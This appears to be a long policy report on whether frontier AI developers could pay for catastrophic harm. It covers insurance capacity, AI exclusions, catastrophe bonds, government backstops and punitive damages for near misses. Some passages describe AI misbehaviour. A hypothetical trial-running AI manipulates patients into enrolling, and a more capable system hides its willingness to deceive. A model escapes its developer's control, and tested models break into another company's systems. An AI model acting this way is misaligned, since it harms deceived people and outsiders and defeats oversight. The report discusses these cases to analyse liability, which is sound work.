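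But it took about 20 years. The first policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. Insurers then removed cyber losses from their general policies and sold separate cover for them. They had enough data to price that cover with some confidence only after a series of large breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at Target, Sony Pictures and Equifax. Some insurers lost heavily, and Semafor reports that they adapted by raising prices, covering less and using better risk models.

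Cyber insurance also seems to have done little to improve security. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, but asked customers for only shallow precautions and enforced them unevenly.

### How much money the industry has

American property and casualty insurers had a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of $1.27 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC (2026), the association of state insurance regulators. Verisk (2026), which supplies insurers with data and standard policy wording, puts it at $1.3 trillion in mid-2026. Against that total, $20 billion looks manageable. In the first half of 2026, the industry's premiums exceeded its claims and expenses by $31.7 billion.

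Most of the surplus isn't available for AI, though. It belongs to many separate companies and has to cover claims from every homeowner, driver and business they insure. A $200 billion AI loss would use up about 15 percent of the total surplus, and a $1 trillion loss more than three-quarters, leaving much less to pay for the next hurricane. In most recent years, insurers worldwide have paid more than $100 billion for natural disasters, but that was for many separate events, and they had decades of data to help them set prices.

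Trout estimates that even a very large corporation with well-understood risks can buy no more than $20 billion of cover, about 1.5 percent of American insurers' surplus.

To decide how much AI cover they can sell, insurers need to estimate what a bad year would cost. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already asks them to estimate their total losses from a terrorism scenario, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud platforms. An essay in AI Frontiers proposes a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks.

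A cyberattack scenario gives some idea of how large simultaneous AI losses could be. In 2023, Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, nearly three times American insurers' surplus. Insurers would pay for only a small part of that loss.

### What developers have bought

The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025). People who knew the policy said this was the most it would pay for emerging AI risks, but another person said the amount was much lower. All of them agreed that it was far too small to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits OpenAI might lose.

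The dispute makes little difference to whether OpenAI could pay for a catastrophe, because even the full $300 million would cover less than a third of the smallest property loss that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. It is also only about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's roughly $90 billion in cash. The $300 million figure is over a year old, and OpenAI may have bought more cover since, but CSIS still used it in 2026.

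OpenAI hired Aon, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, to help it find cover. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on cyber risk, told the Financial Times that "we don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that build AI models. He said insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Brokers earn money by arranging insurance, so Kalinich has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to buy.

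OpenAI is among the developers that have considered self-insuring. One option it discussed was a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it did not have one. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and social media risks.

If a developer with $10 billion moves $2 billion into a captive, the group still has $10 billion. CSIS therefore describes a captive as a way of dividing up a balance sheet rather than a source of new cover. A captive could still help victims if the developer goes bankrupt, because cloud companies and other suppliers should find it harder to reach money that the captive holds for liability claims, so victims might not have to share it with them. But a large claim can empty an underfunded captive.

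Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle with authors who accused it of using pirated copies of their books for training. A federal judge gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025 (Dey, 2025). The case is a good example of correlated losses because Anthropic's decisions about where to get its training data led to claims over about half a million books.

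It also shows how hard such losses are to price. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for willful infringement. For half a million books, the total could be anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic's lawyers warned the court of "potentially business-threatening" damages.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) writes that insurance did not cover the whole settlement. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much Anthropic paid with its own money.

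Anthropic said in its October 2026 prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole may lack expertise as well as capacity.

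Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But it matches what Aon said a year earlier. Anthropic's insurance department also seems to be new, since the company has advertised for a head of insurance to build the function "from the ground up".

### Removing AI from ordinary policies

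Most businesses that use AI have been relying on insurance policies that don't mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI", after "silent cyber", and have begun to end it much faster than they did silent cyber.

In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the standard policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The policy also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The descriptions below come from *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

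| Verisk form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products already sold or work already finished |

Suppose a furniture company uses a chatbot to write assembly instructions, and a badly assembled shelf falls on a customer. Under CG 40 47, the company's insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay. The customer could then collect only what the company can afford. The customer might also sue the chatbot's developer, but would have to show that the developer was legally responsible.

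Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. Others have kept some AI cover but limited it to a small fraction of the policy's total. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

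CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, among others, as actively filing. It also cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

These figures count permissions, which many insurers may not use. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer who spoke to Jergler expects many insurers to adopt the forms soon, but said nobody will know how widely until businesses renew their policies.

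Even before the new forms, ordinary insurance left many gaps. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for an association of insurance companies, charts 14 kinds of AI risk against eight common types of business insurance. By CSIS's count, cover was available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. General liability policies still covered some risks, including bodily injury and damage to physical property, but two of Verisk's three forms remove cover for those two.

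Exclusions could eventually lead to more AI cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, worked with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI on a July 2026 report about AI agents. They estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that didn't mention the risk and weren't priced for it. An insurer that doesn't know how much AI risk it already has can't safely take on more. Once it has excluded AI from its general policies, it can sell AI cover separately and limit the total to what it can afford.

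### Policies that cover AI

A few companies already sell such cover. Since 2018, the large reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla insures businesses for up to $25 million against hallucinations and other failures. AIUC, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. Testudo covers lawsuits over businesses' use of generative AI, and the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026.

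A frontier developer would need 20 policies of $50 million each for $1 billion of cover. Large companies often combine policies in this way, but if the insurers had all passed their risk to the same few reinsurers, those reinsurers might refuse to take any more. A reinsurer covering $50 million policies for 400 customers would already owe $20 billion if one flaw led to a full claim on every policy.

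AXA XL's AI cover, launched in October 2024, avoids some of this problem because it is only for businesses that develop or run their own generative models, not for those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. CSIS says the reason for the restriction is that insurers can inspect a model much more easily when the customer controls it. The restriction also prevents a failure at OpenAI from leading to claims from all of AXA XL's customers at once, but it excludes most of the businesses that might want cover.

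Surveys suggest strong demand for AI cover. Jia and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance saw a need for it, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums to get it. That doesn't show they would pay the price of cover for losses that strike together. In the earlier example, shared failures raised the premium more than eightfold.

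The survey also found more demand among businesses that had already suffered severe AI failures. If the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy, insurers have to charge more, which may put off safer customers.

### Do customers already test developers' ability to pay?

Businesses often refuse to hire a supplier that can't show proof of insurance. If AI companies' customers did this consistently, they would in effect be running a solvency test that no law requires.

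Something like this is happening with smaller AI companies. AIUC audits AI products against its own standard, and Fortune (2025) reports that companies that pass could get better terms on insurance. AIUC's founders expect this to persuade large businesses to adopt those products sooner. A startup that sells a customer-service agent to banks may be unable to win contracts without insurance, which would give it a reason to pass the audit.

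Customers have much less power over frontier developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $1 million a year on OpenAI's models and loses $100 million because of them could recover at most $1 million. The cap has exceptions, such as when someone sues a customer for infringing copyright by using the models. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few developers sell frontier models.

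A customer would also normally ask a supplier for enough insurance to cover the customer's own possible losses, which could be a few million dollars. A supplier could meet that requirement and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Suppliers typically show a certificate that lists the policy's type and limits but often omits its exclusions, so a customer might not notice that the policy excludes AI.

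People who have no contract with the developer can't require proof of insurance. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had no contract with OpenAI, during a test of the models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to improve the wider community's defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case. The limits in OpenAI's contracts don't bind outsiders, and may leave more money for them by reducing what customers can claim. But outsiders still depend on the developer having enough money to pay them.

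Open-weight developers face even less pressure to buy insurance, because anyone can download their models without signing a contract. A hospital that wanted an insured supplier could choose another model, but that wouldn't protect it from an attacker who had downloaded the uninsured one.

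## Can catastrophic AI harm be insured at all?

Private insurers could plausibly cover an AI accident that costs a few billion dollars. For a loss of hundreds of billions, they would need the government to take most of the risk. No insurance could compensate anyone for human extinction, though a government could still charge developers in advance for risking it.

### Berliner's criteria

Economists often judge whether a risk is insurable by eight criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982: the randomness of losses, the largest possible loss, the average loss, how often losses occur, whether the customer knows more than the insurer, the premium, the limits on cover, and whether the cover fits with law and public policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses these to six. The table applies the six to a policy for a frontier developer.

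| Criterion | $5 billion loss | $500 billion loss | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes, for accidents | Yes, for accidents | Yes, for accidents |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Roughly | Size roughly, probability hardly at all | No |
| Losses are independent | Partly | No | No |
| The largest loss is bounded | Yes, by the policy limit | Only by leaving most of it unpaid | No |
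| Insurer and customer can agree on a premium | Perhaps | Not without public support | No |
| Cover doesn't encourage carelessness | With inspections | With inspections, but mistakes cost far more | Not applicable, since cover could never pay |

The first criterion, that losses be accidental, is fairly easy to meet because a developer doesn't choose when to have an accident. The second, that insurers be able to estimate the losses, gets harder to meet as the loss grows. Lawsuits and cyberattacks give insurers some idea of how a $5 billion loss could happen, but no AI accident has ever caused a $500 billion loss.

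Independence is a problem even for the smaller loss, since one faulty model can hurt thousands of businesses. Leung and colleagues find that the failure of a widely used model violates three criteria for insurability: the losses aren't independent, they have no clear maximum, and few customers would pay a premium that reflected both facts.

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss, but victims bear any harm above it. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. At that rate, $5 billion of cover would cost $300 million to $500 million a year, which Google or Anthropic could pay. Finding sellers would be harder, because Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer much more than $500 million of cover.

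The last criterion depends on who buys the policy. A hospital that uses a chatbot can't make the underlying model safer, so insuring the hospital doesn't make the model's developer careless. But a developer controls its models, so its own insurer would have to inspect its work.

### Size, probability and survival

People who call AI catastrophes uninsurable may mean that the loss would be too large for private capital to cover, that nobody can agree on its probability, or that nobody would be left to pay claims or collect on them. These problems call for different remedies.

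Suppose everyone agrees that a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The average loss is $500 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. But an insurer that promised to pay in full would need access to the whole $500 billion. If investors wanted a 10 percent return on that money, the premium would be about $50 billion, or 100 times the average loss. A government can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster, so it wouldn't need to keep $500 billion ready, and it could charge much closer to $500 million.

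Public money doesn't settle the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is, so someone still has to choose a probability before the government can set a premium. The government should charge $5 billion if the true chance is 1 in 100, and $5 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

As Weil points out, no one would be left to sue after human extinction, and even a lesser catastrophe could leave a country without working courts. An insurer that cared only about profit would add nothing to its premium for the risk of extinction, since it would never have to pay. If its policy limit were $20 billion, it would also treat a $10 trillion disaster as no worse than a $20 billion one. Even a perfectly priced private policy would therefore give a developer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

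### Insurance without loss data

The history of terrorism and pandemic insurance suggests that insurers may be able to price AI catastrophes even though none has happened, contrary to a common argument.

Before September 2001, American insurers normally covered terrorism in general policies without charging separately for it, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2014). Earlier attacks in the United States and elsewhere had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, but Trout finds that American insurers hardly reacted. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, out of roughly $80 billion in total damage. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or sharply raising their prices. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before.

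Terrorism insurance later recovered, although the United States had no comparable attack for insurers to learn from. Specialist firms modeled possible attacks, and underwriters say the models are very uncertain but better than nothing. Webel (2022) reports in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* that by 2019 about 78 percent of policyholders bought terrorism cover, at a total cost of $3.7 billion. But insurers sold this cover with a federal promise to share extreme losses, so the recovery doesn't show that they would have returned on their own.

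Covid-19 affected insurers differently depending on whether they had planned for a pandemic. Life insurers had used records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths one might cause, and they did fairly well. Insurers that cover businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. Cyber insurers suffered too, because criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work.

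Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" competently but fail badly with "unknown unknowns", the events they never considered. The life insurers are weak evidence that insurers can price risk without data, because they had plenty of it. Nuclear insurers are a better example, having sold profitable cover for decades with very few accidents to study.

The risk of an AI catastrophe is now recognized, at least in outline, but its likelihood and severity remain uncertain. Insurers who recognize a danger may still sell little or no cover for it. Nuclear insurers stayed in business partly because policy limits capped their losses from the worst accidents. Missing data therefore makes cover smaller and more expensive, but not impossible.

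Insurers can also make a disaster worse if they recognize a danger too late and suddenly withdraw cover. After the 2001 attacks, airlines and builders couldn't get the insurance their lenders required, which grounded flights and stopped construction projects. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that a sudden withdrawal of AI cover could cause similar disruption. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a wider slowdown.

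### The terrorism backstop

Congress responded to the shortage in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a government backstop to pay losses above what private insurers cover. The Act required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and insurers pay no premium for the federal support, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

The backstop applies only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the eligible types of insurance, according to PolicyRisk. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.

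For example, an insurer with $5 billion in eligible premiums has a deductible of $1 billion. If an attack leads to $3 billion in claims on its policies, it pays the first $1 billion and 20 percent of the other $2 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion, and the government pays the remaining $1.6 billion.

The program applies only to the first $100 billion of insured losses each year. Above that, insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing more, so the remaining losses go unpaid unless Congress provides extra money. When total losses are low enough, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on businesses' insurance.

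The federal terrorism insurance backstop expires at the end of 2027. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that both houses of Congress have passed extensions, with the Senate's lasting until 2034. The bills differ, so Congress must still agree on one version. Congress created the program partly to give the private market time to stabilize but has already renewed it four times, so a backstop for AI might be just as hard to end.

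The program has helped keep terrorism insurance available, but no attack has triggered a payment, so nobody knows how well it would work after a disaster. Trout and colleagues call it a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. That description is a little harsh given the surcharges, but these fall on businesses in general after an attack, so they give an individual insurer or property owner little reason to reduce its own risk beforehand.

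The program would not help with most AI catastrophes. A model that escaped its developer's control would not normally count as terrorism. The government also shares only losses that insurers cover, so if insurers excluded AI, there could be no losses for it to share. The program is a poor fit even for cyberattacks. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that it was not designed for them and calls for a separate federal reinsurance program.

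### Yearly loss scenarios

The terrorism program's exercise in estimating losses from hypothetical attacks may be easier to copy. The Treasury has run this "data call" every year since 2016, and nearly all larger insurers have had to take part since 2017.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the exact coordinates and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. The insurers estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, then work out how much they and the government would each owe. One earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion, well over twice the program's cap.

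Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to do this for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already know much of what they need, because a power cut or an epidemic does similar damage whether or not AI helped cause it. Spending on the whole terrorism program is only $4 million to $7 million a year. Lloyd's of London runs its own scenarios, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with more than 700 insurers in the Treasury's 2017 exercise.

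They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and could trigger other catastrophes, so the exercise might have to be much larger than the one it copies. But they argue that no one will know how widely the method can be applied without trying it, and that terrorism also seemed impossible to insure in the autumn of 2001.

A larger limitation is that the exercise assumes the disaster has happened. The government can use it to estimate that a particular attack would cost $240 billion, which is useful for setting a cap or finding insurers that have taken on too much risk. But a premium also depends on the attack's probability, and the exercise doesn't show whether that is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

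### A state insurer that charges for risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the missing probability. Under the proposal, the government would insure developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer training a model above a compute threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The threshold would use "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how much algorithms have improved.

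A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and surveyed experts would estimate their probabilities. If the agency valued a disaster at $10 trillion and the experts gave a training run a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, the expected harm would be $1 billion. Charging the developer that amount would give it a reason to cancel the run unless the run was worth more than the expected harm. For comparison, Trout and colleagues put direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone.

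Developers know the most about their models but would pay less if they understated the risks. Trout would therefore leave a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee and make sure that most of the experts were independent. He would also pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

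Suppose the survey asks experts whether a disaster has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. They predict that 20 percent of them will say yes, but 35 percent do, so those who said yes get a bonus. The method relies on the tendency of people who hold a view to expect more agreement with it than others do. An expert should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common the expert's own view is, so answering honestly is the best strategy if most others are honest too.

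Honest experts can still be wrong, however, and they can disagree so much that the fee depends on how the government combines their estimates. If half put the probability of the $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and half put it at 1 in 100,000, a simple average produces a fee of about $5 billion, with 99 percent of it due to the higher estimate. A geometric average, which gives equal weight to each factor of ten, produces a fee of $1 billion. Later events could not easily show which group was right, because both would expect many uneventful years.

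Pricing by risk would still improve on the federal government's old fees for nuclear plants, which were a fixed amount per unit of maximum power. An operator could lower that fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully.

Trout would spend the revenue on AI programs in the public interest, including safety research. The government would match contributions at a higher rate when several developers supported the same project. Under the standard formula, if four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million in total, while a single developer that gave $4 million would get no match.

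The program could both deter developers and compensate victims for a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, but in the case of extinction it could only deter. Trout notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, so part of the fee would work as a tax on risk. The main obstacle may be political. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to be the last kind of AI catastrophe cover to appear, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to create one.

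### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money instead. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to pass on part of their hurricane and earthquake risk. To buy one, investors put cash into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. They receive regular payments, called coupons, and lose some or all of their cash if a specified disaster happens. Because the money is set aside before the disaster, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

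The AI Frontiers essay on tradeable AI risk proposes that frontier developers issue such bonds. Each developer would pay a basic coupon plus a surcharge set by an independent index of its safety practices. A developer with weak security or poor testing would pay more every year, even if nothing went wrong.

Under the essay's assumptions, investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. They would also want an extra return of four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain, which brings the coupon to 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. By the essay's estimate, this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

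At the same prices, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up all the money in advance, and that the bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

Investors would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. A bond that pays only after a court awards damages could leave victims without money for years. One that pays when an AI system does something measurable, such as gaining access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but it might pay after a harmless event or fail to pay after a terrible one. A bond could also pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set amount. That avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

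Hurricane bonds attract investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to crash, so investors could lose money on their AI bonds and their shares at once. The essay suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would be a sign the risk was higher than developers had assumed. But investors might instead avoid the bonds because they found them too hard to understand.

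The market price would also reflect little of the severity of the worst disasters, because an investor in a $500 million bond loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 trillion. Only the safety surcharge could make a developer pay for the risk of damage beyond the bond's value, and only if the people running the index took that risk into account.

### Making developers pay for near misses

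Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of harms for which no one could collect damages afterwards. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay compensation for the actual harm. Punitive damages, which courts can add to a victim's compensation, would cover the larger risk the developer had taken.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them get seriously ill. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A more capable system equally willing to deceive might have hidden that willingness until it could do far more damage.

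Suppose the patients' injuries are worth $20 million, and the court finds that releasing the system carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developer would owe the $20 million plus $1 billion in punitive damages, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its cost. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe even though it could never pay for one.

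The proposal depends on near misses being common. The fewer there are, the larger each award has to be for them to add up to the full $10 trillion.

| Near misses for every catastrophe | Punitive damages needed in each |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 10 | $1 trillion |

No developer could be relied on to pay $1 trillion, and the poorest would struggle to pay even $1 billion. Punitive damages therefore reduce the judgment-proof problem without removing it. Insurance may not solve the rest of the problem, because some states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages.

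### Can courts do this?

Trout doubts that judges and juries can estimate these risks. Different courts could reach very different figures from the same facts. If one side's expert says 1 in 100,000 and the other's says 1 in 1,000, the award in the example could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. Trout also thinks developers might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

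Weil agrees that courts would need better methods and says safety researchers should prioritize developing them. He also argues that liability doesn't require society to agree on how dangerous AI is, since developers pay only for harm that happens. That is true of ordinary compensation, but his punitive damages would require a court to estimate the risk that experts disagree about.

The law would also have to change. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior, and they have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. A new statute could drop that requirement, but the Constitution would still limit the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional.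 The award in the clinical trial example is 50 times the compensation.

Another objection is that developers might prevent only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. The developer in the example could add a filter that blocks manipulative messages to patients. The lawsuits would stop, but the model might be just as likely to deceive people in other situations. The larger risk would then remain, and the public would have lost an early warning of it.

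Weil replies that courts should look at how the developer could most cheaply have prevented the small harm. Punitive damages should be low if a simple filter would have prevented it without making a catastrophe less likely, and high if the developer would have had to fix the model's tendency to deceive. Courts would then award the most for accidents whose prevention also makes catastrophes less likely. But a court would have to estimate how much a precaution the developer didn't take would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

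Weil's reply does not cover dangers that give no warning. If a model is likely to behave well until it can do enormous damage, courts may have no near misses to punish. In that case, Weil says, governments may need to approve AI models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

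## Would an explicit solvency rule make AI development safer?

An explicit solvency rule could make AI development safer, but probably not by requiring a minimum level of assets, which would keep out poor developers without making the others more careful. Compulsory insurance could make developers more careful, provided the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones.

### A minimum level of assets

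In his 2005 article, Shavell compares asset requirements with compulsory insurance. He assumes that the government can see what people own, but not how careful they are or how much they gain from a risky activity, so it can exclude them from that activity only for having too few assets.

One of his examples, restated in millions of dollars, shows a drawback of requiring minimum assets. An activity has a 1-in-10 chance of causing $100 million of harm, however careful people are, so the expected harm is $10 million. Two-thirds of people would gain $5 million from the activity and should stay out, while the other third would gain $15 million and should go ahead. Anyone with less than $50 million expects to lose less than $5 million, so without a rule, even low-gain people with assets below that level take part. A $50 million asset requirement stops them, but it also excludes high-gain people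 who have less than $50 million.

If the law instead requires $100 million of insurance cover, anyone with at least $10 million can pay the fair premium, but only people who gain more than $10 million will want to pay it. The insurance rule therefore admits many of the worthwhile participants that the asset rule excludes.

Shavell shows that the best asset requirement is always lower than the potential harm. People with almost enough to pay already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them does more harm than good. But Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* finds that a complete ban on people who can't pay may be best when care makes an accident smaller rather than less likely. Some AI precautions reduce harm in this way, such as being able to shut down a misbehaving model quickly.

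### What insurance adds

An asset rule doesn't change the incentives of developers that meet it. A developer with $10 billion in assets would meet a $10 billion requirement, but it could still lose only $10 billion.

The earlier example shows how insurance could change this. The developer has $10 billion in assets and might cause a $50 billion catastrophe, and each extra $69 million of yearly safety spending halves the risk. Suppose the developer must by law buy insurance for the $40 billion it couldn't pay itself, and the insurer charges a fair price.

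| Rule | Spending on care | Yearly risk | Premium | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $69 million | 1% | None | $169 million |
| Insurance, and the insurer can observe care | $230 million | 0.2% | $80 million | $330 million |
| Insurance, but the insurer can't observe care | $65 million | 1.04% | $422 million | $587 million |

If an insurer can observe how much care a developer takes, it will charge a safer developer a lower premium, so the developer spends the best amount on safety. If the insurer can't observe this, the premium is the same whatever the developer does. Paying the premium also leaves the developer with slightly less to lose in an accident, so it takes slightly less care than it would without insurance.

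Even in that case, the developer bears the full expected cost of its work. It would abandon a project bringing in $400 million a year that it would have accepted without the requirement. Insurance can therefore stop projects that aren't worth their risk, even if the insurer knows little about how the developer runs them.

Shavell finds that solvency requirements tend to do harm when the victims are a firm's own customers, because customers can already refuse to buy a risky product or insist on a lower price. He also doubts that compensating victims is the best reason for these requirements. Lawsuits are expensive, and one American survey found that victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid. The main reason for a solvency rule is therefore to prevent harm to outsiders.

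### Strict liability without proof of funds

Liability insurance covers only what a court could make the developer pay, so a developer that expects to win every lawsuit has little to insure. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's frontier AI report, therefore warns that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause.

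The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill to strengthen developers' liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make a developer that trains with more than 10^26 operations strictly liable if its model caused a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

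The bill doesn't require insurance, a bond, a guarantee or any minimum level of assets. A judgment-proof developer would therefore owe its victims more but be no more able to pay them. It might not become more careful either, since the poorest firms in the numerical example spent nothing on care even under strict liability.

Two of the bill's provisions could give victims a richer defendant. A company that manages a developer's day-to-day AI work is also liable, though passive investors and lenders are not. And if several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims can collect the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a small company modifies an open-weight model from Meta, and the result causes a catastrophe within five years of the model's release. Meta would have to pay if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. But if the original developer had little money, victims might have nobody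 else to sue.

The bill has no exemption for a startup that trains a frontier model, although the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says that startups wouldn't be liable. The bill does exempt universities, unless they are among the model's frontier developers.

Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability because many victims already have health or other insurance. Companies would buy liability insurance for the same injuries and pass the cost on in their prices, so the public would pay twice. The model bill avoids much of this cost by applying only to catastrophes.

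### A narrow mandate and a specialized insurer

In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes that frontier developers be required to carry insurance and be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The liability would be exclusive, so a hospital or bank that used the model would owe nothing. Insurers would have to cover only the developer for such an event, which would leave them more capacity.

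He would also cap liability at well above what developers could pay. He argues that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would mostly reduce how much AI work developers do, without making them more careful. His argument rests on a guess about how well extra precautions work. In the numerical example, a firm rich enough to pay for a $400 billion catastrophe would spend $438 million a year on care. A $200 billion cap would reduce this to $369 million and double the remaining risk. But the cap would make no difference to a firm with less than $200 billion to lose.

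In his later article, Trout compares two ways to design the insurance mandate.

| | The design he rejects | The design he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers can't exclude the usual catastrophes |
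| Self-insurance through a captive | Allowed | Banned |

He expects that under the design he rejects, insurers would sell many small policies and learn from claims which customers are risky, as they usually do when entering a new market. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on one customer has to study that customer's models beforehand instead of waiting for claims.

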